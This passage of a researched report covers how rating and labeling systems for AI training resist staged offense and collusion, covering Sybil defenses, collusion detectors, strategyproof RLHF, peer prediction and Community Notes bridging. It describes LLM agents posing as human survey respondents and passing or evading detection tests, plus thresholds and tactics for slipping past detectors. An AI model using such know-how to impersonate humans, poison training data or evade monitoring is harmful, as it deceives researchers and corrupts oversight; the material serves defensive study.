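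| Vouching | The trust of existing members | People who know no members can't join |
| Proof of personhood | A different willing person for every account | People without suitable documents may be shut out, and others may lose their anonymity |

A minimum account age is easy to enforce and would hinder a campaign that starts suddenly, but it would do little against a group that already has old accounts. It may also delay the people best placed to explain a new word, such as members of a community that has just joined the platform.

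A fee of $5 per account would add $300 to the cost of 60 accounts and $50,000 to the cost of 10,000. It could stop a hobbyist from creating thousands of accounts without much affecting a company or government. But if the target is a rare word, even 60 votes might be enough, and a fee that makes 60 accounts expensive would also keep out many honest people.

*Solidago* (2022) describes a system of the same name for collecting comparisons from the public, in which trust starts with users whom the operators already trust and spreads as people vouch for one another. This lets people join without paying, but members can also vouch for friends who intend to cheat. The paper notes that earlier systems of this kind did not guarantee a limit on one account's influence, and that even approved participants may be malicious or have their accounts hacked.

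Proof of personhood means checking that every account belongs to a different living person, for example with an identity document or a scan of the face or eyes. It is the most direct defense against one person running hundreds of accounts, but it doesn't prevent hundreds of real people from colluding. In the network that targeted Vietnamese activists, it could have removed the duplicate accounts but not the authentic ones.

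These checks can also distort the data from honest raters. Someone who faces harassment has good reason to avoid giving a platform a passport or a face scan. If many such people stayed away, the remaining raters would probably report less offense, given the differences Kumar and colleagues found. Some designs reduce this risk by having a separate organization check each user and tell the platform only that the user is unique. Users then have to trust that organization instead.

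A reputation system can accommodate more than one standard. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a method that limits the harm from each malicious user and protects every group of honest users at the same time, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. This would suit communities that sincerely disagree about whether a word is offensive. But the method is meant to help users decide whom to deal with, and a developer who trains one classifier for everyone still has to choose a label.

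### Raters run by language models

Language models have made it cheaper to operate many convincing raters. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an automated survey respondent based on OpenAI's o4-mini. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, which researchers use to catch careless participants. Its answers fitted the age, income and education it was assigned, and it could follow an instruction to bias a poll. It also typed 17 every time it was given a question that instructed humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi.

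Later evidence suggests that AI respondents are common on some platforms but that better tests can catch most of them. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on people they had met in person and on several AI agents. They kept the five that best separated the two groups, including measures of typing and instructions that only a machine would read. They then ran a survey on seven platforms.

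Only 2.4% of the people the researchers had met failed any of the five tests. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among Mechanical Turk workers recruited through another company. Some of those who failed may have been humans who looked up answers or pasted text, so the rates don't exactly measure the share of AI agents.

The suspicious answers also changed the results. When asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, participants on Mechanical Turk gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

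The tests caught every attempt by six agents whose designers tried to avoid detection without knowing what the tests were. A seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practice on them, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for humans, and cost $6.23 to run when participants earned $1. The researchers conclude that such an agent would be too slow and expensive for anyone who wants to make money from surveys. They advise changing the tests regularly so that designers can't prepare for them.

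*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes the people now using these agents as participants trying to earn a few dollars. A political or commercial campaign that wanted to change a label would not need to make a profit, so cost would deter it less. At $6.23 a session, 60 sessions would cost about $374. Getting 60 accounts would be harder, because the researchers found that the platforms with low failure rates had enrollment procedures that seemed to prevent people from launching many agents at once.

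Even a strict identity check shows only who opened the account, not who writes the answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a small study on Prolific, which advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". On a page with an open-ended question, 45% of participants copied or pasted text. That is much higher than the 6% who failed the AI tests on the same platform, probably because the 45% includes people who answered most of the survey themselves but asked a chatbot for help with one question.

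These are studies of surveys, so they don't show how many paid labels or preference comparisons come from AI. The risk to labeling is plausible because some researchers recruit from the same marketplaces, as Ju and colleagues did. Ordinary check items would offer little protection, since a capable model can label them accurately and give false answers only about the disputed word. In *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) recommend several layers of changing defenses instead of a single test. For labeling, these could include identity checks at enrollment, monitoring of how raters type and move through tasks, and random assignment. Random assignment would limit the influence of any AI raters that got past the other defenses.

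## Detecting raters who act together

Checks on individual raters usually miss a group that lies about only one word, but developers can compare raters with one another to look for signs of coordination. This has worked well against fake and hijacked accounts that act in bulk. It works much less well against real people who pretend to be offended, because sincerely offended people can leave the same pattern in the data.

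### Shared targets, close timing and correlated errors

Colluding raters may judge the same items, judge them at nearly the same time, or make the same mistakes more often than independent raters would.

If two raters each pick 50 of 10,000 posts at random, each post that one of them picks has a 0.5% chance of being among the other's 50, so they should share 0.25 posts on average. The chance that they share ten or more is about 3 in 100 trillion. A platform with 100,000 raters has about 5 billion pairs to compare, but it would still be very unlikely to find even one such pair by chance. Smaller overlaps are much weaker evidence of coordination, because about 0.2% of pairs, or nearly ten million, would share three or more posts by chance.

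The calculation depends on the raters choosing posts at random, which people don't do. If two strangers follow the same subject and both pick their 50 from the same 250 posts, they will share ten on average, so the developer should expect the overlap that looked almost impossible. A fairer test would compare the pair with other people who follow the same subject.

News has a similar effect on timing. If an article quotes five posts, thousands of readers may open and report all five within the hour without coordinating. The Taylor Swift fans who reported deepfakes of her had the same target and acted at about the same time, but they were sincere.

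Correlated errors can reveal a group even when the platform assigns the posts. If two honest raters are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will both be wrong on about 1% of posts. Independent errors are therefore very unlikely to explain why two raters both call a harmless word offensive in ten posts out of ten. The raters may be colluding, but they would also give ten matching labels if they both sincerely believed that the word was an insult.

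A developer also has to measure agreement specifically on posts that contain the word, because collusion on those posts may barely change overall agreement. Two honest raters with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of posts. If the word appears in one post in 1,000 and two colluders always agree on those posts, their overall agreement rises only to 82.02%.

### Catching groups that move in step

Facebook built *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013), one of the best-documented systems of this kind, to catch fake Likes. *CopyCatch* treats users and pages as two sets of points and draws a line for every Like. It looks for a group of at least *n* users who all liked the same *m* pages, with all the Likes for any one page falling within a short window. The windows for different pages can be months apart, so a group's earlier Likes still count however long it waits before liking another page. A looser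 version also catches users who liked most of the pages but not all of them.

In their example, the limits are 20 users, five pages and one week; the real limits are secret. Someone with 1,000 accounts could then use all of them on four pages without being caught, but could add at most 19 Likes a week, or about three a day, to any further page.

Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that the system had caught and found that all 22 had produced their Likes deceitfully. Malicious browser extensions were responsible for 13 groups, fake accounts for five, and malware, stolen passwords or tricking users for the other four. This is strong evidence that the system rarely accused innocent groups, but none of the 22 consisted of real people who had agreed to act together. The investigators could confirm deceit by finding out how the Likes were made, whereas people who pretend to be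 offended press the button themselves and leave no malware to find.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe a more general system called SynchroTrap. It works in three steps:

1. Two actions match if they involve the same target, or come from the same internet address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
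2. The similarity of two users is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If one user flagged 10 posts, another flagged 15, and eight of the flags match, their similarity is 8 ÷ (10 + 15 − 8), or 47%.
3. The system links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set of users as a group.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Security specialists checked random samples and confirmed as malicious 99% of the sampled accounts caught for page Likes, 99.7% of those caught for Instagram follows, and all of those caught for three other activities. Facebook's existing defenses had missed most of the accounts.

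These figures measure how often the system was right when it flagged someone, but not how many campaigns it missed. Facebook discarded groups below about 200 accounts because smaller ones were more likely to include innocent users. The system would therefore have missed a campaign of 60 people against a rare word. The linking step could also pull in innocent users, because it adds a user to a group even if they resemble only one member.

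Attackers can also spread out their actions over time. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one target without being caught, but the limit is too high to give much practical protection. For a week divided into one-hour windows, their formula allows a 50-digit number of accounts. The true maximum may be far lower, and spreading out a campaign takes time and money. This matters less to volunteers than to the spammers Cao and colleagues describe, who had customers and deadlines.

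Attackers can try to hide by also behaving like ordinary users, such as by following celebrities. FRAUDAR, a method from Carnegie Mellon University, counters this by looking for unusually dense groups of connections while giving less weight to connections with popular accounts. The same weighting should help when a news event leads many users to report the same post, because those reports would count less as evidence of collusion.

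According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Algorithm Detects Online Fraudsters*, FRAUDAR picked out more than 4,000 previously unidentified accounts in data on 41.7 million Twitter users. Schaffhauser (2016), in *Carnegie Mellon Algorithm Uncovers Online Social Site Fraudsters*, reports that 57% of the followers in the suspicious group and 40% of the accounts they followed were labeled fraudulent, compared with 12% and 25% in control groups. The method found a suspicious part of the network, but a platform that punished everyone in it would have punished many accounts without confirmed signs of fraud.

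All these systems need repeated actions on the same targets. Sixty people who each flag different posts containing a word may share no target. A developer could treat the word as the target, but then everyone who sincerely complained about the word that day would also match.

### Timing a raid from outside

Researchers can sometimes connect a group's actions on one site with its discussions on another. Hine and colleagues did this for raids, in which many users of 4chan's /pol/ board post abuse on the same YouTube video. They examined comments on 19,568 videos linked in 10,809 threads on the board. For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while the thread was active.

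Hine and colleagues used cross-correlation to measure how closely the timing of posts in a thread matched the timing of comments on a video. This method slides one series of times along another to find the delay at which they match best. Suppose people post in a thread at 10:00, 10:07 and 10:20, and comments appear under the video at 10:03, 10:10 and 10:23. Of the nine gaps between a post and a comment, three are exactly three minutes and no other gap occurs twice, so the best estimate of the delay is three minutes. The researchers measured the delay relative to the length of each thread and expected it to be close to zero during a raid.

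Videos that received more hateful comments during the thread than before it were more closely synchronized with the thread, and the difference was statistically significant. Closely synchronized videos also tended to share commenters with other videos in the sample, as they would if the same people took part in several raids.

This is good evidence that raids happened, but Hine and colleagues do not claim they can tell whether a particular video was raided. Any popular link can send a burst of visitors to a video. The hateful comments helped distinguish raids from ordinary interest. This clue is missing in staged offense, because its participants sound like people objecting to hate.

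### Collusion among people who label data

Paid raters usually work through assigned tasks, so shared targets and close timing may reveal little about whether they are acting together. According to the survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), methods based on social connections suit contests better than labeling marketplaces, where workers don't communicate with one another. Researchers have therefore focused on patterns of agreement.

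*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that colluders do particular harm to methods that combine labels on the assumption that raters err independently. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) looks for raters who violate this assumption. If raters err independently, their accuracies determine how often they should agree. For example, with two possible labels, a rater who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 80% of the time should agree on 74% of items. The method collects the agreement rates of all pairs in a table, looks for a set of raters whose rates are consistent with independent errors, and puts the rest in a second group.

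The agreement rates don't show which of the two groups is honest. To identify the honest group, Traganitis and Giannakis need to know either that most raters are honest or that one particular rater can be trusted. With one trusted rater, the method can in principle work even if most of the others are colluding.

They tested the method on 5,000 simulated items and 60 raters, each of whom labeled about a fifth of the items. When the colluders gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the correct answer on the rest, the method identified them almost perfectly. It did worse when the colluders imitated honest raters by making independent mistakes on the items they weren't attacking. When these colluders also attacked only a small share of the items, the method put all 60 raters in one group and detected nobody. Raters in a campaign against one word would act in just this way, and might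 need to lie about only one item in 1,000.

Other tests use colluders who are easier to notice. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated colluders who answered every task and all gave the same randomly chosen label, with malicious labels making up as much as half the data. Its method gives a label less weight if the rater was likely to answer that task anyway, and it resisted the colluders better than a simple majority vote. People who answer only when they see a certain word would not stand out by answering every task.

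*Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a detector that represents workers as points in a network and learns to recognize three patterns of collusion. Such detectors need examples of known colluders, which are hard to obtain. *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (2020), a survey of research on paid-for likes, followers and reviews, says that human annotators often supply these examples. In one widely used dataset, the annotators could search the web for clues and use their intuition. A high score on such data shows that a detector agrees with the annotators, who may have mistaken an unusual community for a fraudulent one.

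### When a sincere minority looks like a bloc

Suppose 1,000 people rate posts containing a certain word, and 60 of them call every post offensive. The 60 may belong to a small community in which the word is a familiar insult, or they may have agreed on a message board to pretend that it is. If they would give the same ratings at the same times in either case, a program that uses only those records can't tell the two cases apart. It therefore can't reject the hoax without also rejecting the community's sincere ratings.

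Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups can keep giving identical answers. Similarly, Jagabathula and colleagues showed that colluders can imitate an equal number of honest raters.

Ratings can still provide weak clues of coordination. Sincere people might excuse a news report that quotes the word but object when someone uses it against them, while a careless bloc might label every use offensive. However, some people sincerely object to every use, and a careful bloc could learn to make exceptions, so the clue is most useful against groups that haven't anticipated this check.

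A developer who can't tell the groups apart by their ratings needs evidence of another kind:

| Evidence | What would suggest staging | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planning records | Organizers tell members to pretend | The record may not show who took part, and an opponent could forge it |
| Account links | Many accounts share a device, browser cookie or internet address | Strangers can share an address, and one sincere person can run several accounts |
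| Earlier behavior | Members used the word in a friendly way until the campaign began | People can learn a new meaning, and new accounts have no history |

Planning records are the strongest evidence because they can directly show whether the offense was sincere. The 4chan post that announced Operation O-KKK stated its purpose openly, but organizers are not always so explicit. Hine and colleagues note that calls for raids could get /pol/ users banned, and that some posts consisted of a link and the words "you know what to do." Because sincere protesters also plan, a planning record must also show that the offense was feigned.

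Account links can show that one person controls many accounts, but they can't show what that person believes. They are also easy to misread. Cao and colleagues found that more than 100,000 people a day logged in to Facebook from each of a few internet addresses, probably because large networks often route many customers through one address. A shared browser cookie is more specific, but family members may share a computer.

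Earlier behavior is useful because a group would have to prepare well in advance to fake it. If 50 of the 60 had happily used the word the week before, their sudden offense would look suspicious, though less so if a newspaper had just reported that extremists were using the word as a code. The developer should therefore compare the raters with people who read the same news but had no connection to the suspected campaign.

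### What a false accusation costs

Even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms if staged campaigns are rare. Suppose 1,000 groups complain about words in a year, and 20 of them are pretending to be offended. A detector that flags 90% of the staged groups and 5% of the sincere ones will flag 18 staged groups and 49 sincere ones, so only 27% of the groups it flags will be staged.

A group's earlier use of the word can help show whether its offense is staged. Suppose friendly earlier use is ten times as common in staged groups as in sincere ones. If this evidence is independent of the detector's mistakes, finding it in an accused group raises the chance that the group is staged from 27% to 79%. That may justify setting the group's labels aside, but there is still about a one in five chance that doing so would punish people who meant what they said.

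The Facebook systems imposed substantial penalties. Users whom CopyCatch caught lost some of their Likes from the past month and could not like any pages for the next month. SynchroTrap caught 730,000 accounts through their page Likes in one month. Its precision for page Likes was 99%, so about 7,300 of those accounts may have been innocent. Many of the correctly caught accounts also belonged to victims. In a sample of accounts caught installing harmful apps, attackers had taken over 64% through malware or social engineering.

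If a developer deletes the labels of a sincerely offended group, the classifier will learn from everyone else that the word is harmless and will leave up posts that hurt the group. The group's members may then stop reporting abuse, which would make the next dataset even less representative. The people a detector wrongly accuses may also be those who most need moderation, given what Kumar and colleagues found about victims of harassment.

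Milder responses reduce the harm. SynchroTrap asked suspicious accounts to pass a test that is hard for software, and canceled only the actions that matched those of others in the group. Such a test would spare sincere people, but it would not stop people who are pretending. Traganitis and Giannakis keep the labels of suspected colluders but combine them into a single vote. This is safer than deleting the labels, though 60 sincere people would still get only one vote. When a word is disputed, a developer can instead keep the group's labels out of training until it has looked at the outside evidence and asked other raters.

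### Rules that remove the reward for lying

Developers could avoid judging raters' sincerity if lying gained raters nothing. In voting theory, a rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other voters report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to raters who compare an assistant's answers. They assume that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, and that the developer wants the assistant to maximize the raters' average satisfaction.

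They prove that two existing training methods are not strategyproof. In one of their examples, two raters value a pair of answers as follows:

| | First rater | Second rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, true value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Answer B, true value | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Answer A, after the first rater lies | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B, after the first rater lies | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

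If both raters are honest, the assistant learns to give answer A. If the first rater stages offense by pretending to dislike a feature that only answer A has, the assistant learns to give answer B, which that rater prefers. In the worst case, a single rater who lies can make the trained assistant almost worthless to the group as a whole.

Complete protection can greatly reduce rater satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the satisfaction that the best assistant would provide, or 1% for 100 raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can ignore what almost everyone wants. The 1/*k* figure is a worst case, so the loss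 on ordinary data could be much smaller.

Their own method gives better results but leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the assistant that does best under a cautious reading of those medians. A rater who exaggerates can't move a median far, just as one billionaire barely changes a town's median income. The guarantee requires that the developer can adjust each feature of the answers without affecting the others, which is often unrealistic for language.

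Under that condition, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The assistant also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. But part of the guaranteed limit on its error is proportional to the number of raters, so doubling the raters would require four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant. Even if all the raters want the same thing, the guarantee is weaker than it would be for one rater.

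### From one liar to a coalition

The definition considers one rater who changes their answers while everyone else's stay fixed. It doesn't cover people who change their answers together, and a simple case shows that the protection does not extend to them. Suppose an assistant can use or avoid each of two harmless words, X and Y. The table shows how much each of three raters would gain or lose if it avoided each word:

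| | Avoiding X | Avoiding Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | +3 |
| Carla | −5 | −5 |
| Median | −1 | −1 |

The assistant avoids a word if its median rating is positive. When all the raters are honest, neither median is positive, so the assistant uses both words. Ana gains nothing by lying alone. If she pretends to be offended by Y, the median for Y becomes +3, so the assistant avoids Y and she ends up one point worse off.

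Now Ana and Ben agree that Ana will pretend to be offended by Y and Ben will pretend to be offended by X. Both medians rise to +3, so the assistant avoids both words. Ana and Ben each gain two points, and Carla loses ten. Two raters who coordinate can therefore defeat a rule that is safe against any one liar. The example assumes that the developer estimates everyone's reported preferences perfectly, so collecting more comparisons would not help.

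Other strategyproof rules have the same weakness. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that two ways of combining preferences are strategyproof if everyone's preferences have a similar mathematical form. In one of them, voting by issues, raters vote separately on each question the assistant will face. If raters decide on each word by majority vote, Ana and Ben can make the same deal.

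The other rule, random dictatorship, picks one rater at random and does what that rater wants. If everyone answers honestly, Ana gains two-thirds of a point on average. If she and Ben both ask the assistant to avoid both words, each gains one and a third points on average. Random dictatorship limits the influence of a small group, since 60 of 1,000 raters have only a 6% chance of deciding the outcome. But the limit applies to accounts, so one person with 60 of the 1,000 accounts has the same 6% chance.

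A large enough group doesn't need a deal. In the earlier example of preference comparisons, honest raters preferred the normal answer by 80 to 20. If each vote came from a different person, 61 campaigners who all preferred refusals would be enough to move the median to their side.

Strategyproof rules also count a rater as honest if the rater's answers reflect what they want the assistant to do, even if they are faking offense. Someone who isn't offended by a word but wants the assistant to avoid it, perhaps to embarrass the company, can therefore vote honestly for refusals, and the rules don't discourage those votes.

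A developer can instead defend against a certain total number of false answers, whoever gives them. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues propose such a defense for assistants that learn from comparisons as they arrive. It makes the system keep exploring options that an attacker may have made look bad, and its guarantee holds as long as the number of altered comparisons stays within a known limit. Sixty false votes would then count the same whether they came from sixty people or one. However, the attacker in their model intercepts and changes honest answers, and the developer has to guess the limit in advance.

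### Paying raters for informative agreement

Peer prediction pays raters for honesty when nobody knows the right answer. It tries to pay only for agreement that carries information about the item. The simplest scheme, paying raters whenever they agree with another randomly chosen rater, would let them all earn the maximum by calling everything offensive.

One version compares two kinds of agreement. It pays one point if two raters give the same label to the same post, and deducts one point if one rater's label for a second post matches the other rater's label for a third. Suppose half of all posts are offensive and honest raters are right 90% of the time:

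| What both raters do | Agree on the same post | Agree on different posts | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Call everything offensive | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Reverse every honest label | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Call a post offensive only if it contains a word found in half of the posts | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The scheme removes the reward for guessing and for always giving the same label. But raters who all reverse their labels earn as much as honest ones, and raters who label posts by whether they contain a common word earn more, because it is easier to agree on that than on whether a post is offensive.

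Coordinated lying can therefore be an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can earn more by acting differently while the others carry on. Suppose raters judge every post honestly except those containing one rare, harmless word, which they all call offensive. On those posts, a rater who joins the lie always matches the others, while an honest rater, who calls them offensive only by mistake, matches the others 10% of the time, so even a rater who cares only about money should join.

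In this example, a group loses money by lying unless it makes up more than about 44% of the people rating posts with the word. If it makes up 10%, each false label costs a member about 0.56 points on average. At ten cents a point, however, 60 false labels would cost the group only about $3.35. The payment scheme also has no effect on flags and thumbs votes, because nobody is paid for them.

*Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* mentions a payment scheme for two workers that was designed to resist collusion and then extended to larger groups. Such schemes might help with paid labeling, but they have to avoid punishing minorities. If 6% of raters are sincerely offended by a word, they will usually disagree with the person they are paired with and can earn more by hiding their opinion. Pairing them with members of their own community would remove that pressure, but a staged group that claimed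 to be a community would get the same protection.

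## Rater diversity and agreement across groups

Ratings alone often aren't enough to distinguish people who pretend to be offended from a sincere minority, but a developer can still limit how much any one group influences what a model learns. Three common methods, often lumped together as "diversity", are recruiting varied raters, keeping their disagreements in the data, and requiring agreement among people who usually disagree. Each hinders a different attack. Requiring agreement protects best against a one-sided campaign, but it is also the most likely to miss harm to a small group.

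### What each defense hinders

| Defense | Attack it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting varied raters | A campaign whose members all come from one background | Members can claim whatever background the developer needs |
| Keeping every rater's answer | A group that wins narrow majorities | A small group that loses every vote still shifts the average |
| Requiring agreement across groups | A one-sided bloc, even a large one | A group can run accounts that seem to disagree, or can block agreement |

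Keeping disagreement means training on the share of raters who object to a post instead of on the majority label. In the earlier example of panels of five randomly chosen raters, suppose that only the colluders call a word offensive. If 10% of raters collude, majority voting labels just 0.9% of the posts containing the word offensive, while the average share of objections is 10%. If 60% collude, the figures are 68% and 60%. Majority voting therefore gives colluders less influence than shares do when they are a minority of raters, but more when they are a majority.

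Keeping disagreement in the data preserves the answers of sincere minorities. It also lets a developer who later learns of a campaign recalculate the results without the campaigners' ratings. These are stronger reasons for keeping it than any effect on the average.

### Varied raters in the DICES data

Most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per item. If 6% of a rater pool belongs to a community that understands a certain insult, a random panel of five will include nobody from that community 73% of the time.

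*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used far larger panels. In the more balanced of its two parts, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, which combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as a judgment that it was unsafe.

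Safety experts at Google judged the same conversations as the crowd and disagreed with its majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the expert saw a problem and the majority did not, while the reverse happened in 4%. A varied crowd is therefore not necessarily more cautious than a specialist. But the experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying a stricter rule rather than noticing harm the crowd missed.

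Recruiting by quota would limit a campaign whose members describe themselves honestly. With equal quotas for 12 groups, campaigners who all belong to one group could fill at most a twelfth of the places, or about 8%. However, the DICES raters reported their own backgrounds on an optional form after finishing the work. Someone with Sybil accounts could enter a different background for each.

The quality checks would not have caught a careful campaigner either. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from rater error.

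### Choosing a jury

Developers who collect varied answers must still decide how much each should count, and *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets them make that choice openly. The system learns to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as one with half its seats for women and a quarter for Black raters. The system fills the seats with matching people from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and returns the median result.

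The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments, and analyzed the juries of 16. Those juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members as the original dataset's implicit jury, which was 74% white. They reversed about 14% of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve more contentious comments, on which two random annotators disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the other comments.

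This is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, because there was no correct answer to compare them with. The system did predict the chosen jurors' own ratings with 41% less error than the standard classifier.

A jury also limits a campaign to the seats its members can fill, but it can give them more influence than their share of the raters would. Suppose 20 of 10,000 raters belong to a small community, and 60 campaigners falsely claim to belong to it too. If a developer gives the community three of 12 seats, the campaigners will hold 2.25 of them on average, or 19% of the jury, though they make up only 0.6% of the raters. Gordon and colleagues recognize that their method depends on accurate information about who the raters are, and that a developer could also choose a prejudiced jury by mistake or on purpose.

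### How Community Notes requires agreement

Bridging means scoring an item by its support among raters who usually disagree with one another. Under max-min agreement, the simplest version in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), an item's score is the lowest rate of agreement it receives in any group. If 90% of one group and 20% of another accept a statement, it scores 20%. A statement with 60% and 55% acceptance scores 55%, so it ranks higher.

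The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original model, which they built when X was still Twitter:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater tendency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

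The overall mean reflects how readily people call notes helpful, and a rater's tendency reflects how generous that person is. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. When a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. X doesn't ask raters for their politics. It estimates all these numbers from the ratings by finding the values that predict them best. X can show a note to everyone if its quality score reaches 0.40 and it meets some further conditions.

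If every "helpful" rating comes from one side, the model can attribute the ratings to the note's quality or to a viewpoint the note shares with those raters. The fitting procedure penalizes large values for both to avoid reading too much into a few ratings, but it penalizes quality five times as heavily, so the model attributes most one-sided support to viewpoint.

The table below fits the formula to a single note, assuming an overall mean of 0.2 and raters of average generosity whose viewpoints are fixed at +1 or −1. The strength of the penalty comes from Laprevotte's calculation in *Needs More Ratings* (2026) that every note in effect starts with about nine ratings that pull its quality toward zero.

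| Ratings | Note quality | Note viewpoint | Quality reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpful, all from raters at +1 | 0.12 | 0.58 | No |
| 100 helpful, all from raters at +1 | 0.13 | 0.66 | No |
| 5 helpful from +1 and 5 not helpful from −1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | No |
| 10 helpful, half from each side | 0.42 | 0 | Yes |
| 100 helpful, half from each side | 0.73 | 0 | Yes |

In this example, ten supporters from both sides can raise the quality score higher than a hundred from one side can. No number of supporters from one side could raise it above about 0.13. The protection is weaker against raters near the middle. If all the supporters had a viewpoint of 0.3, enough of them could raise the score to about 0.55.

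Surveys of Twitter users suggest that bridging finds notes with broad appeal. Wojcik and colleagues compared it with an earlier rule, under which 84% of ratings had to be "helpful". People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the earlier rule. Republicans found the bridging notes more helpful by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about three. In a later survey, the reduction in agreement was 26%. The researchers worked for Twitter and were testing its product.

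The drawback is that most notes never appear. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the post. Some of the rest receive too few ratings. Others stay hidden despite mostly positive ratings because the support is one-sided, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

### From explanatory notes to offense

Community Notes contributors rate explanations, so using the same method to label offensive words is an extrapolation. Meta's *Community Notes* similarly describes the company's own version as a way to add context to posts that may be misleading or confusing. A note usually makes a factual claim and cites a source, so a skeptical reader can check the claim and accept it. Someone who calls a word offensive is reporting a reaction, and people who don't share it have nothing comparable to check.

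A developer who adapted bridging would have to decide which label requires agreement across groups. Bridging helps against staged offense only if "offensive" requires it, because a one-sided campaign then can't produce that label alone. If "harmless" requires it instead, the same campaign can keep the word from being cleared just by objecting.

The developer would also need to know which divisions matter. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds that ratings on X divide along a second axis, largely independent of left and right, which it provisionally interprets as trust in institutions. X's model has only one axis, so people on the left and right who distrust institutions can look like a broad coalition even though they are on the same side of the second axis. A campaign to embarrass an AI company might draw on such people. Adding axes may help, but a model with many of them could treat differences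 in humor or writing style as important divisions.

### Tests of manipulation

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues tested whether a coordinated minority of raters could keep helpful notes hidden. They ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The colluding raters marked down helpful notes that leaned to one side and rated everything else honestly.

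The share of targeted notes that the algorithm wrongly held back began to rise when colluders made up about 5% of raters, and reached 100% when they made up about 20%. Other notes were almost unaffected. To suppress 90% of the targeted notes, colluders had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarized the other raters were and whether those raters preferred to rate notes from their own side.

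X's algorithm filters out raters whose judgments often disagree with the final verdicts. Like a reputation system, this filter failed once enough raters colluded to change the verdicts.

These simulations show that bridging can give a minority a veto, but the percentages are uncertain. The simulated colluders always knew which notes were truly helpful, but real ones would make mistakes. The baseline was also poor, since the algorithm held back roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes in most tests even when every rater was honest.

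Staged offense would more often need to do the opposite and push a bad label over the threshold. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) studies the corresponding attack on notes, in which one group controls accounts that appear to hold different viewpoints. The researchers used real ratings from X to calculate how many extra ratings the group would need to make each recent note look widely supported. They ran the attack only in simulation.

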